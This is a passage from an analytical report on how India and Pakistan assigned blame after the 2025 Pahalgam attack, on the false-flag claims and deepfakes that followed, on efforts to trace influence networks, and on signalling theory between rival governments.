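India did so that evening. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri read out a prepared text and took no questions, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special briefing by MEA* (2025). His only sentence about evidence was that officials had briefed the cabinet's security committee on the "cross-border linkages" of the attack. He did not describe these links, name TRF or Lashkar, or identify a gunman. He then announced that India would suspend the Indus Waters Treaty, close the land crossing at Attari, cancel a class of visas for Pakistanis,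 expel Pakistan's military advisers and cut the staff of the two high commissions from 55 to 30. The Wire's *India Expels Pak Attaches, Pauses Indus Waters Treaty* noted that this was the first official statement to implicate Pakistan directly.

The accusation came a little over a day after the attack. Misri's wording was narrower than that of many headlines. He demanded that Pakistan give up its "support for cross-border terrorism" but never said that it had ordered the killings.

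On 24 April, Pakistan's National Security Committee called the attempt to link Pakistan to the attack frivolous "in the absence of any credible investigation and verifiable evidence". Its statement, published by Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025), described violence in Kashmir as an "organic backlash" against Indian rule and matched most of India's measures with its own. The same day, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told Sky News that Lashkar was extinct and so could have no offshoot. It is unclear whether India had also made its accusation through diplomatic channels. When a journalist asked about this on 25 April, saying that Asif had denied receiving any formal allegation, the foreign ministry's spokesperson refused to discuss diplomatic conversations (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of the Weekly Press Briefing by the Spokesperson*, 2025).

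Late that night TRF withdrew its claim and "unequivocally" denied involvement, according to ThePrint's *LeT offshoot TRF retracts Pahalgam attack claim, blames 'hacking' for earlier statement* (2025). The group said an "internal audit" had traced the first message to a "coordinated cyber intrusion", which it blamed on Indian agencies. ThePrint reports that TRF had never withdrawn a claim before. The UN experts date the retraction to 26 April, probably because it appeared so late at night.

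On 26 April Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif said Pakistan was open to a "neutral and transparent" investigation, according to Dawn's *PM Shehbaz says Pakistan open to 'neutral, transparent' probe into Pahalgam attack* (2025). By then Indian police had issued wanted posters for three men, two Pakistanis and an Indian, whom they described as Lashkar members, according to Gulf Today's *Pakistan ready for 'neutral probe' into Kashmir attack after India threats* (2025). On 30 April US Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged Pakistan to cooperate with the investigation and both sides to calm down, DW reported.

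India gave its fullest public account of the evidence on 7 May, hours after its missile strikes. In the Ministry of External Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Secretary* (2025), Misri said investigators had found the attackers' "communication nodes" in Pakistan, that known Lashkar accounts had reposted TRF's claims, and that intelligence had an "accurate picture of the planners and backers". India had also told the UN's sanctions monitors about TRF's role as a cover for Pakistan-based groups in December 2023 and again in May and November 2024. This last point is the strongest, because India made the link before the attack. Misri published none of the intercepts, posts or names behind the other points.

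The next day Misri went further, arguing that India could not be the side escalating the conflict because "the original escalation was by Pakistan on the 22nd of April" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Foreign Secretary's Statement*, 2025). This treats the massacre as an act of the Pakistani state. The evidence he had listed, which concerned a militant group and Pakistan's record of tolerating such groups, gives reason to suspect that the state was involved but does not show that it ordered the attack.

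### Whether the retraction is believable

TRF's explanation is not absurd, because people hijack accounts during crises, as the Karachi port authorities said had happened to theirs on 9 May. But TRF's claim stood for three days and was repeated the day after the attack, which does not fit the "brief and unauthorised message" described in the retraction. A group with its own channels could have disowned a false claim within hours, in a letter or a second post.

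India's National Investigation Agency (NIA), which handles terrorism cases, later offered technical evidence. ThePrint reports that, according to the NIA's charge sheet, the claim came from an internet address in Battagram in north-western Pakistan, and the denial came from a Telegram account registered with a Pakistani mobile number and from an address in Rawalpindi. The NIA also points out that the outlet that issued the denial was new, but this proves little because a group that had lost control of its old channel would need a new one.

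If the addresses are right, the first message probably was not an Indian intrusion, though users can appear to be in another country by routing their connection through it. Nobody outside the Indian government has published a check of the data. The Pakistani army has its headquarters in Rawalpindi, but more than two million people live there, so an address in the city does not identify who was typing or for whom they worked. Most likely, TRF or people with influence over it regretted the claim once they saw the reaction. TRF has since resumed claiming attacks. It claimed the shooting of two migrant labourers in Kulgam on 31 July 2026, according to The Week's *Terrorist attack in J&K's Kulgam* (2026).

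### What later investigations and foreign governments said

Indian investigators questioned 1,055 people, according to *From Pahalgam Attack To Operation Sindoor* (2025) in the government magazine New India Samachar. In late July 2025 Indian forces killed three men whom India identified as the attackers, and Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament that tests had matched their rifles to cartridges from the meadow. The NIA filed its charge sheet on 15 December, almost eight months after the attack. News On AIR's *NIA Files Chargesheet in Pahalgam Terror Attack Case* (2025) lists seven accused, counting Lashkar and TRF as one organisation. The 1,597-page charge sheet names a Pakistani handler, Sajid Jatt, and three Pakistani attackers, according to the Srinagar newspaper Greater Kashmir.

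Accounts of who fired changed during the investigation. ThePrint first reported four gunmen, two of them local. The UN experts counted five. The police posters showed two Pakistanis and an Indian, but all three attackers in the charge sheet are Pakistani. India's investigation thus confirmed its early suspicion of Lashkar but changed its early identification of the gunmen. The same government voiced the suspicion and investigated it, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

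The Wire's *US Designates The Resistance Front as Foreign Terrorist Organisation* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the United States designated TRF a terrorist organisation and called it a Lashkar "front and proxy" that had claimed the attack. In the quoted statement, the United States describes the group but does not accuse the Pakistani government of ordering the attack.

The UN experts were more cautious. Their report gives the views of three unnamed member states. One said the attack could not have happened without Lashkar's support, another said TRF and Lashkar were the same thing, and a third rejected both views and said Lashkar was defunct. The experts did not choose between them and noted that their reports rely on what member states contribute. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, nevertheless told parliament that India had obtained UN recognition of TRF as a Lashkar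 proxy responsible for Pahalgam. The Wire's *In Parliament, Jaishankar Celebrated UNSC's Acceptance of TRF as a Terrorist Entity* showed that the UN report does not endorse any state's position.

Most foreign governments had accepted India's conclusion long before these documents appeared. Clary's Stimson Center paper cites Joshua White, an analyst and former US official, who attributes this to Pakistan's long record of supporting militants, since India had released little information tying Pakistan to TRF. That record is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but relying on it to settle who was responsible for this attack would have produced the same answer if India had been wrong.

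### Pulwama, Delhi and Islamabad

India was faster in 2019, when its foreign ministry blamed Jaish-e-Muhammad on the evening of the Pulwama bombing and accused Pakistan of giving the group's leader, Masood Azhar, freedom to operate. The public evidence was also better than at Pahalgam, because Jaish released a video of the bomber and never retracted its claim of responsibility. But the bomber was a young man from Indian-administered Kashmir, so although the video established which group was responsible, it did not show what role, if any, the Pakistani state had played.

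Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, offered on 19 February to act if India supplied "actionable intelligence". India handed over a dossier on 27 February, the day after it bombed Balakot. A month later Pakistan said it had questioned 54 detainees and found nothing connecting them to Pulwama. The NIA took until August 2020 to charge 19 people, including Azhar.

India and Pakistan assigned blame differently after bombings on consecutive days in November 2025. A car exploded near Delhi's Red Fort on 10 November and killed more than a dozen people. Two days later the Indian cabinet called it a terrorist attack by "anti-national forces" and named no country, although investigators were already looking at a cell with suspected links to Jaish. On 11 November a suicide bomber killed 12 people outside a court complex in Islamabad. Sharif blamed groups backed by India the same day, and India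 called the charge baseless. A faction of the Pakistani Taliban claimed the bombing. When Pakistan announced arrests that week, it said the cell behind the Islamabad attack had taken its instructions from Pakistani Taliban leaders in Afghanistan.

Pakistan can thus be as quick to accuse as India. Its accusations also tend not to distinguish supporting a group from controlling it. The information minister, Attaullah Tarar, cited the March 2025 hijacking of the Jaffar Express, a passenger train, as a sign of Indian involvement in terrorism, according to The News' *A year after Pahalgam, Pakistan calls out India for not sharing evidence* (2026). The UN Security Council report attributes the hijacking to the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group, and does not mention India. That omission is weak evidence against Indian involvement, because the report's experts repeat what governments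 tell them and their mandate is al-Qaida and Islamic State. But by saying it holds "incontrovertible proof", Pakistan is asking outsiders to accept an unpublished file, which is what it criticises India for doing.

India's restraint in naming Pakistan after the Delhi bombing may have stemmed from the previous crisis. As the fighting ended in May 2025, Indian officials let it be known that India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. After that, blaming Pakistan for an attack would commit the government to much more than before, which gave it a reason to wait until it was ready for the consequences. No Indian official has confirmed that the cabinet reasoned this way.

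### False flags and the Kulgam deepfake

A false flag is an attack carried out or staged so that another party gets the blame. Pakistanis had accused India of such operations well before Pahalgam. In the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), the security analyst Salma Shaheen described a possible future crisis in which a state uses a false flag as disinformation.

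The accusation that India had staged the Pahalgam attack spread within hours. *Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that hashtags such as #IndianFalseFlag and #PahalgamDramaExposed trended that day, many of them from Pakistani accounts. Posts claimed that India had killed its own people to defame Muslims and win elections. By 23 April the Speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly, Sardar Ayaz Sadiq, had called the attack a "false flag operation" (National Assembly of Pakistan, *NA Speaker Condemns the tragic Incident in Pahalgam*, 2025). In the same statement he said that India's failure to prevent it, with more than 800,000 troops in the region, was an embarrassment. The two charges contradict each other, because a government that staged the attack did not fail to prevent it.

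Tarar was still making the accusation on the first anniversary of the attack. His main evidence was that the police had registered their first information report, the document that opens a criminal case in India, within ten minutes of the attack, even though the station was some distance away. If that is true, it is odd and India ought to explain it. But a wrong time on a form is much more common than a massacre planned by the police, and the timing has no bearing on who the gunmen were. Neither Tarar nor Sadiq offered a witness, a document or a defector, the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that any state ordered an attack.

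The false-flag story spread easily because it needed no fabrication. India had accused Pakistan without publishing its evidence, so anyone could infer that it had none. The retraction also helped the story spread. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, presented the claim and its withdrawal in *Pahalgam attack* as part of a pattern of "confusion and chaos" around the Indian account.

According to Agarwal, Pakistani accounts and accounts that favour an independent Sikh state also circulated AI-generated pictures of bodies as if they documented the attack. Distorted limbs and traces of the generating tools' watermarks showed that the pictures were synthetic. One picture, of a supposed TRF "martyr", worked against the false-flag story, since a dead TRF fighter would have meant that TRF was there. Agarwal gives no counts of these images, so his article does not show how much of the online argument they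 made up.

Blame also fell on people inside India. Agarwal reports that Kashmiri Muslims, including students in three northern Indian states, were assaulted and threatened with eviction amid rumours and songs calling them traitors. When a government blames a foreign state for an attack, some of its public may extend the accusation to a minority at home, whatever the government intended.

The Kulgam attack of November 2026 produced a more sophisticated fake. Gunmen on motorcycles wounded the three CRPF men at about 2:15 pm on 11 November. That evening IANS's *Defence experts blame Pak-backed 'overground workers' for Kulgam terror attack* (2026) quoted several retired officers who pointed to Pakistan and its local helpers. One of them, P. K. Sehgal, said nobody yet knew which group the attackers belonged to, whether they were local, or whether they had acted alone. He still offered two explanations,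 one of which was that Pakistan often stages attacks before snow closes the mountain passes.

Another Indian commentator, Praful Bakshi, spoke to the news agency ANI that day. He called the attack very sad, said Indian intelligence had slipped up somewhere, and urged the security forces to go on the offensive. Within about a day, a deepfake of the interview appeared to show him calling the attack a false-flag operation to draw attention away from protests by the opposition Congress party, which was demanding the resignation of the head of India's election commission.

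In *Defence Expert Praful Bakshi Didn't Call Kulgam Attack a 'False Flag Operation'*, Anika K (2026) found the original footage through a reverse image search. Two detectors flagged the audio, one rating it 99.1% likely to contain generated speech. The Indian army's fact-checking unit also confirmed that the clip was fake. The fact-check appeared at 4:58 pm on 12 November, less than 27 hours after the shooting.

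The deepfake appeared to show an Indian defence expert doubting the Indian account, which the false-flag campaign after Pahalgam had lacked. Readers expect a Pakistani minister to deny Pakistan's involvement, so they learn little from the denial. They give more weight to an Indian expert who seems to be speaking against his own side. The maker also chose a plausible speaker, because Bakshi really had criticised the security services, and tied the claim to a real political dispute. There was no official finding about the attackers to contradict the claim. Investigators' suspicions about a local man and two Pakistanis became public only in the following days.

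### Does fast blame make war more likely?

People who criticise quick attribution seldom set out the argument in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A government can accuse a state within hours, but evidence about the group behind an attack, and about any state behind the group, takes weeks or months to gather.
2. Once leaders have accused a state in public, their voters expect them to act, and it costs them more to back down.
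3. The accused government denies everything, and after that it can't arrest suspects or share information without seeming to confess.
4. Both governments are therefore left with fewer peaceful options than if the accusation had waited for the evidence.
5. Governments with fewer peaceful options are more likely to go to war.

India accused Pakistan a day after the Pahalgam attack, but its charge sheet took almost eight months and named different gunmen from those on the first posters.

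The claim that public blame then pushes leaders towards force is much harder to establish. As soon as they heard about Pahalgam, Clary and most other observers expected India to strike, because it had done so after Uri and Pulwama. Jaishankar (2025) told parliament in *Statement by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar on the special discussion* that the attack had crossed India's red lines and that India had to show there would be serious consequences. If that is how the cabinet saw it, it decided to hit back because of the attack, and the accusation only made that decision public.

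The other cases do not show whether blame leads to war. After the 2008 Mumbai attacks, India's foreign minister pointed to Pakistan within two days, but India did not strike. Pakistan blamed India on the day of the Islamabad bombing and did not strike either. India named no country after the Delhi bombing, and no fighting with Pakistan followed. This pattern could arise because blame leads to war, or because governments that have already decided not to fight keep their accusations vague. Even when India blamed Pakistan quickly, it waited 12 days to strike after Pulwama and 15 after Pahalgam. There are too few crises to separate these explanations, and neither government has published the minutes that would help.

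The argument that a fast public position can limit a state's options is stronger for denials than for accusations. When Asif declared on 24 April that Lashkar no longer existed, he made it harder for Pakistan to detain any Lashkar member over Pahalgam. Two days later his prime minister offered to join a neutral investigation into the attack, which other Pakistani officials had already explained as either a local backlash or an Indian plot.

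India tells critics that its accusation was not hasty because it rested on decades of evidence. At the Ministry of External Affairs briefing on 8 May, Misri recalled that India had captured one of the Mumbai gunmen alive, a Pakistani member of Lashkar, and had given Pakistan extensive evidence. The cases in Pakistan had made no progress. After militants attacked the Pathankot air base in 2016, India let a Pakistani team visit the site and shared phone records and DNA, again without result. Misri called new proposals for a joint inquiry "delaying tactics" and said Pakistan used such evidence to cover its tracks. In this view, waiting gives the attackers time to hide. India also said its intelligence showed that further attacks were coming.

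This is a good reply to the demand for a joint inquiry but a weaker one to the demand for evidence, because a government can refuse to investigate with its rival and still publish what it knows. India had 15 days to do so between the attack and the strikes. It may have held back intercepts because publishing them can reveal how an agency collects them, but it could still have shown the Lashkar accounts' reposts, which were public when they appeared. India has also not published the intelligence about further attacks, on which Misri mostly based his argument that India had to "pre-empt" as well as punish.

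Pakistan responds that India shared no evidence at all. After the strikes, its Press Information Department published a statement saying India had acted "without a shred of evidence" and had ignored a sincere offer of a neutral investigation. The statement added that foreign journalists had toured the alleged camps on 6 May and were due to visit more the next day. Pakistan is largely right about the lack of shared evidence. India put little before the public, and there is no sign that it sent Pakistan a dossier before the strikes. It had not done so in 2019 either.

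Pakistan's conduct weakens its case. According to Misri, Pakistan objected to naming TRF in the UN Security Council's press statement of 25 April, when the group had not yet withdrawn its claim of responsibility. If Pakistan was confident that it had no link to TRF, it had little to lose by letting the name appear. A tour of empty buildings also could not show who had used them in April, since an attack on them had been widely expected for two weeks.

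Waiting for full evidence would also give false stories time to spread. At the 2022 Stimson event, Shaheen cited the Indian missile that accidentally flew into Pakistan on 9 March that year. India did not publicly acknowledge it until 11 March, and she warned that false stories could spread during such a delay. The same risk applies after a massacre, when television channels will name a culprit whether or not a minister does. A government could avoid both problems by saying early which of the four claims it can support and which it is still investigating. On 23 April 2025, India could have said that a group had claimed the attack, that India had linked this group to Lashkar in its reports to the UN, and that it did not yet know who had given the order.

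## Tracing who made and spread the fakes

Fact-checkers showed in less than 27 hours that the Bakshi interview was a deepfake, but they did not find out who had made it. A checker needs the clip and, ideally, the original footage to expose a fake. Tracing who made or spread it requires finding out who posted the clip first, who operates that account, and whether anybody pays or instructs the operator.

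### What the clues can show

Bots are accounts run by software, and they can be recognized by posts that appear around the clock, at regular intervals or in volumes nobody could type. In a coordinated human network, people run many accounts under false names and push the same message. Their posting has normal breaks for sleep and meals, but reused text and profile pictures can reveal the network. Partisan influencers post under names their followers know, so identifying who spread a fake requires no tracing, though someone else may have made it.

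A state can use bots, paid staff or friendly influencers, so the posts alone rarely prove that a government is behind them. Proof usually requires evidence the public can't see, such as a platform's location records, a record of payment or an insider's testimony. A third country with its own interests may also make or spread fakes.

Most clues also have innocent explanations. People may paste identical text because they agree with it. Posting hours suggest a time zone, but India is only half an hour ahead of Pakistan. A burst of new accounts may come from an organised campaign or from a government unblocking the platform, as Pakistan did with X on 7 May 2025.

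### Two networks in the 2025 crisis

The most detailed study of coordination during the crisis is Recorded Future's *Influence Operations and Conflict Escalation in South Asia*. The company, which sells security intelligence, found two networks of fake accounts that it named Hidden Charkha (pro-Indian, more than 900 accounts) and Khyber Defender (pro-Pakistani, more than 300). Both had been active for years.

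Within two hours of the Pahalgam attack, Hidden Charkha accounts blamed Pakistan. At 8:43 that evening, Pakistani time, Khyber Defender accounts began posting the hashtag #indianfalseflag together. Hidden Charkha's accusation came about a day before India's official one. That timing would fit volunteers acting without instructions, but also a government that wanted others to accuse Pakistan before it was ready to do so itself.

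Hidden Charkha's operators seem to have been people with office jobs. Over two years, their accounts posted mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Indian time, with a pause from noon to one. Software could have followed the same schedule, but the volume was low enough for people to handle. At the peak of the crisis, the two networks posted a little over 1,000 times a day, or about once per account. Many of Hidden Charkha's profile pictures came from AI image generators. To avoid detection, some of its busiest accounts used generated portraits in which a veil or the corner of a building partly hid the face. Some accounts posed as news outlets or fact-checkers.

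Khyber Defender was easier to trace. Its accounts posted graphics with the logo of Team 64, a company and activist collective in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province, and some said they were posting on its behalf. The network supported Imran Khan while he was prime minister and turned against him after he lost office in April 2022. Recorded Future infers from this that the network supports whichever government is in power, but the shift would also fit loyalty to the army, which had fallen out with Khan.

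Recorded Future could not establish that either government supervised or controlled the network aligned with it, and it thinks patriotism likely motivated both. Its label "state-aligned" therefore refers only to what the accounts posted. Few genuine users responded to either network.

The networks were also not necessarily the source of what they spread. Before the fighting, Khyber Defender circulated two forged Indian military documents, one of which claimed that Israeli troops operating Indian air force equipment were hurting morale. Recorded Future traced at least one of the documents to an earlier post by a separate anonymous account, @War_Analysts, but could not trace it further back.

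### Influencers who advocated false posts

The Indian influencers who reached far larger audiences acted openly. On 9 May The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account with 462,700 followers on X, told readers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury news that harmed India even if it was true. Khan and colleagues at CSOH also quote a commentator with 286,700 followers who praised users as the "electronic warfare arm of the motherland" for spreading stories of a coup in Pakistan and attacks on Karachi and Lahore.

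Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, told Article 14, an Indian news site, that the amount of disinformation was comparable to 2019. He said it was new in India for people to publicly justify spreading it. He suspected that some were using the language of information warfare to cover their embarrassment at having been wrong. If so, a boast the next morning is poor evidence that the person knew the story was false when posting it. The Jaipur Dialogues post is better evidence of intent, because it gave people instructions for handling stories they had not yet seen.

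Sinha also doubted that these people were part of a real information operation, since nobody running one would announce that the aim was to lie. According to Article 14, the Indian government and armed forces rebutted rumours of attacks inside India but not the false reports that Indian forces were in Karachi, Islamabad and Lahore. The government benefited from those reports, but neither this nor its silence shows that it arranged them.

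On the first night of the fighting, Mohammed Zubair, Alt News's other co-founder, identified many pro-Pakistani accounts that were posing as members of the Indian army.

Influencers can also coordinate. On the night of 12 May, The Jaipur Dialogues, Kreately Media and at least three other large Indian accounts published near-identical posts claiming that leaking radiation had caused a "medical emergency in Pakistan". They used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and The Jaipur Dialogues added a forged government letter. Khan and colleagues conclude that the posts, all from around midnight, were synchronised. That is plausible, but they found the posts by searching for "medical emergency in Pakistan", so the results were bound to share that phrase. Exact posting times would help to show whether the accounts planned the posts together or rushed to copy the first one. Khan and colleagues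 make a similar inference about Pakistani users who repeated, almost word for word, a false claim that Indian troops had raised a white flag.

### The accounts BOOM located in Pakistan

BOOM's *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) examined who had posted clips that BOOM had already debunked. Four accounts appeared repeatedly: @InsiderWB, @Baba_Thoka, @Hawkss_eye and @abubakarqassam. @Baba_Thoka posted a deepfake in which General Dwivedi announced that the army would cut its non-Hindu soldiers by more than half. Other accounts, which praised Pakistan's army and the Pakistan Muslim League-Nawaz, the prime minister's party, amplified such posts.

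In November 2025 X introduced "About this account", a feature that shows where a user is based. It placed the cluster in Pakistan, including several accounts whose profiles carried the Indian flag and Indian political slogans. Some of the cloned voices also used Urdu words, and more than one mispronounced the first name of Nitish Kumar, then chief minister of the Indian state of Bihar. In the Chaudhry deepfake, linguistic clues pointed towards India. An accent is weak evidence by itself, because it may come from the voice-cloning tool rather than the scriptwriter.

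X's location data has limits too. X's head of product said the data would be 99.99% accurate after an update, a figure that Fortune (2025) could not verify. X warns that travel or a virtual private network (VPN) can distort the location shown, according to Euronews (2025). ThePrint reported that the feature placed Alt News in the United States and accounts of the Indian conglomerate Adani in Germany. Users can also choose to show only a region, and several accounts that had been listed in Pakistan soon switched to "South Asia".

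These errors matter less for BOOM's cluster than for single accounts. Somebody in India who uses a VPN for privacy is unlikely to appear to be in Pakistan by accident, and even less likely to do so while posing as an Indian patriot and posting fakes about the Indian army. An Indian could fake a Pakistani location to frame Pakistan, but would have had to do so with several accounts before anyone knew that X would publish locations.

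However, the location does not identify an employer. Rebelo and colleagues list the marks of a troll farm, an organisation that pays people to post under false identities: synchronised activity, rapid amplification by seemingly unrelated accounts and invented Indian personas. They call the campaign a coordinated influence operation but write that it is "not clear who is behind" it.

Amit Malviya, who runs the BJP's online operations, said the feature had exposed a conspiracy against India, because many accounts favouring the opposition Congress party were in Pakistan, Bangladesh and elsewhere. Pakistani media used the same feature to claim that Indians were posing as Israelis and as Baloch critics of Pakistan. Both claims may be partly true, but neither side accounted for how often the feature is wrong.

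### Older operations and the two armies

Investigators have come closest to establishing state involvement in cases from before the 2025 crisis, in which platforms shared or acted on data that outsiders could not see.

In April 2019, about five weeks after the Balakot air strike, Facebook removed 103 pages, groups and accounts from a network in Pakistan. The company said its investigation had linked them to employees of ISPR. Some had posed as Kashmiri community pages.

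In 2022 Twitter (now X) suspended a network that praised the Indian army, and it gave the network's data to outside researchers. According to Technologistan, a Pakistani technology site, the data covered 1,198 accounts and Twitter named India as the presumptive country of origin. Grossman, Tianshi and colleagues (2022) analysed the network for the Stanford Internet Observatory in *My Heart Belongs to Kashmir* but did not say who ran it. Many of the account holders claimed to be Kashmiri.

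The Wire, relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that Facebook staff had used location data to trace some similar accounts to a building in Srinagar. The building belongs to the Chinar Corps, the Indian army formation responsible for the Kashmir valley. Facebook did not announce this finding and delayed removing the accounts. Twitter also seems to have kept quiet about the army, out of fear for its employees in India. A platform may therefore know which state is behind a network and not tell the public. Clemson University (2024) later described activity on Facebook and X that looked like a return of the same campaign, alongside a pro-Pakistani operation on X.

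The largest documented operation was Indian Chronicles, named by EU DisinfoLab, an NGO in Brussels. It had run since 2005 and had no proven link to a government. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020) counted more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries. The operators took over the names of defunct organisations with access to the United Nations, including one that had represented the canned food industry, and used them to criticise Pakistan in Geneva. One of these organisations listed an American law professor as attending a UN meeting in 2007, the year after he died. The Indian news agency ANI repackaged the network's articles for readers in India.

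Machado and colleagues traced the operation to the Srivastava Group, an Indian business group, mainly through website registrations. The people behind it had registered more than 550 domain names, often with the same email addresses. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament named in the report, objected to parts of it. EU DisinfoLab corrected some details but noted that he had not disputed that one of those email addresses was used to register the website of a Brussels think tank, the South Asia Democratic Forum. According to Scroll's *What the EU NGO report claiming to have uncovered a 15-year Indian disinformation campaign tells us*, the investigation found no evidence of ties to the Indian government. ANI's editor called the report an attempt by Pakistan and its proxies to damage the agency. Machado and colleagues warned that tracing registrations would work less well in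 future, because people who set up such sites now register them anonymously.

### China and the Rafale debris

ThePrint quoted the November 2025 annual report of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, as saying that, according to French intelligence, China had started a campaign to hinder sales of the French Rafale fighter in favour of its own J-35. The report said China had used fake accounts to spread AI and video game images of "debris" from planes that Chinese weapons had destroyed.

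French officials had made a narrower accusation that July. According to *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet*, an Associated Press report published in The Independent, a French intelligence service said defence attachés at Chinese embassies had disparaged the Rafale to other governments. French officials also described an online campaign that used AI-generated content and doctored images of wreckage, and French researchers counted more than 1,000 newly created accounts that promoted Chinese technology. But the officials said they could not link the campaign to the Chinese government. The commission's text merged the finding about the embassies with the unresolved question of who ran the accounts.

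China's foreign ministry did not point out this mistake. Asked about the AI images, spokesperson Mao Ning said that the commission had "no credibility to speak of" and that its report was itself disinformation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2025*, 2025).

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission then withdrew the claim. Its *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) removes the references to AI images, fake accounts and French intelligence, and changes the Chinese aircraft to the J-10. It still says that China "actively participated" in a disinformation campaign by spreading mislabelled photographs and video game clips. The added sources include posts by two Chinese state newspapers under their own names.

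One of those posts is a doubtful example. On 7 May *China Daily* wrote on X that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Indian-administered Kashmir, citing an Indian newspaper. India's Press Information Bureau rejected the claim. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, later said he had seen evidence of three Indian losses, including one Rafale, so the post's number was about right, whatever else was wrong with it. The AI debris images existed, but there is no good public evidence that the Chinese state made or distributed them.

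### Accusations without published evidence

In his article on the aftermath of Pahalgam, Agarwal writes that 75% of the "false flag" posts came from accounts with links to earlier pro-government or pro-military messages in Pakistan. He credits "several fact-checkers" without naming them, and does not say how many posts they examined or what counted as a link. Even if the figure is right, it would be weak evidence of state control, because many Pakistanis support their army and more of them would say so in a week when India was threatening to attack.

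Indian officials have blamed Pakistan's main intelligence agency, the ISI. Nanjappa (2026), in *ISI's new war on India targets PM Modi with deepfakes and disinformation*, quotes unnamed officials saying the agency runs social media accounts and activates sympathisers whenever Modi travels abroad. They name no accounts and show no posts, and much of what they say is a forecast. Deshpande (2026), in *Operation Fake News*, reports that most fakes about India's armed forces "are traced to Pakistan" but does not say who traced them or how.

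Attribution claims can gain authority as others repeat them. *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Indian PM to Incite Student Protests* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records that Indian intelligence agencies had detected a surge of deepfakes, "allegedly from Pakistani sources", in which Modi threatens student protesters. AI wrote the summary from press coverage, and the OECD says the entries do not represent its views. Citing the entry as confirmation therefore only repeats the Indian agencies' claim.

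Pakistani accusations have the same weakness. *Digital Fog of War*, a brief from the Institute of Strategic Studies in Islamabad, says that India used micro-targeting and an exaggerated disinformation campaign to obscure the facts, and it treats the wild reports in Indian media as deliberate. The reports were obviously false, which is evidence about the broadcasters, but their falsity doesn't show that the government instructed them.

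Independent research partly supports each side's allegations. BOOM found that people in Pakistan likely ran a deepfake campaign against India's commanders, and Recorded Future found that people in India likely ran hundreds of fake accounts against Pakistan. Neither study traced the activity to a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency.

### How often the trail reached a government

None of these investigations ties a deepfake from May 2025 to a government, and the maker of the Chaudhry clip is still unknown. False content can be connected to a state only where officials posted or repeated it under their own names. Examples include the video game montage on a Pakistani government account, the Karachi photograph that an Indian minister shared and the fake *Daily Telegraph* page that Pakistan's foreign minister cited. These cases show that an official spread a fake, but not who made it or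 whether the official knew it was fake.

Tracing takes longer than a four-day conflict because most of the useful evidence accumulates slowly. Recorded Future needed two years of posts to detect lunch breaks in Hidden Charkha's posting pattern. BOOM published its findings almost seven months after the ceasefire, relying partly on a location feature that did not exist during the fighting. The Indian Chronicles operation had been running for about 14 years when EU DisinfoLab first reported on it.

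Evidence also disappears. BOOM found that the network's central accounts periodically deleted their posts, and it could not estimate the network's size because X had suspended many of its accounts or withheld them in India. Fact-checkers want harmful accounts removed quickly, but they then lose the record they need to trace them. X now also charges for TweetDeck and for the interface that software uses to collect posts, both of which researchers relied on.

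The platforms could work much faster, since they have login addresses and device records from the start. They would still have to decide whether to publish a finding against a government that can block their service or arrest their staff. Facebook and Twitter both hesitated to do so in Kashmir.

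## What fakes do to signals between the two governments

A government that sees a video of a rival general during a crisis usually has no time to find out who made it, but must still decide whether the video is evidence of what the rival will do next. Political scientists worked out why governments believe each other long before deepfakes existed, and their answers help separate fakes that could mislead a government from fakes that could mislead only its public.

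### Signals, indices and audience costs

Governments in a dispute have good reasons to bluff, so their statements about their intentions are weak evidence by themselves. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence they give each other into signals and indices. Anyone can send a signal, whether or not it is true. A minister who plans an invasion can announce that he wants peace as easily as one who does not. Jack Snyder's profile of his colleague, *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes an index as behaviour that is "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Moving field hospitals up to a border, for example, is an index of preparations for war.

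Snyder equates signals and indices with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is not perfect, because some indices cost nothing. An overheard remark, for example, is convincing because the speaker did not mean the listener to hear it.

As the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo summarises the reasoning, an action is costly if it uses up significant resources that the state can't recover or severely limits what the state can do later. A rival learns nothing from an action that costs nothing, because governments with good and bad intentions could both take it.

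Fearon (1994) argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that leaders can make their threats harder to abandon by speaking in public, because backing down would then hurt them politically at home. This political damage is called audience costs. In Fearon's model of a crisis, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and audience costs rise for as long as the public confrontation continues.

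Suppose, in a made-up example, that a leader expects to lose 10 units of political standing by going to war, and that each day of public confrontation adds 2 units to the loss from backing down. Backing down does the leader less damage for the first four days, and fighting does less after the fifth. A leader who expects to lose only 4 units from war reaches that point after two days. Leaders who dread war therefore tend to back out early, before the loss from doing so grows, and a rival who is still making threats on the fourth day probably means them. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies.

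Later scholars have disputed much of this. Some studied past crises and found few in which the public had punished a leader for dropping a threat. Others argued that autocrats also face audience costs if elites can remove them and foreigners can see that risk. This matters for Pakistan, where a leader may worry more about army officers than about voters.

Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a threat made only in words can carry information if making it risks damaging relations on other matters, because a bluffing government then has something to lose. But the measures of April 2025 left India and Pakistan with so few ties that a threat from either could not do much more damage.

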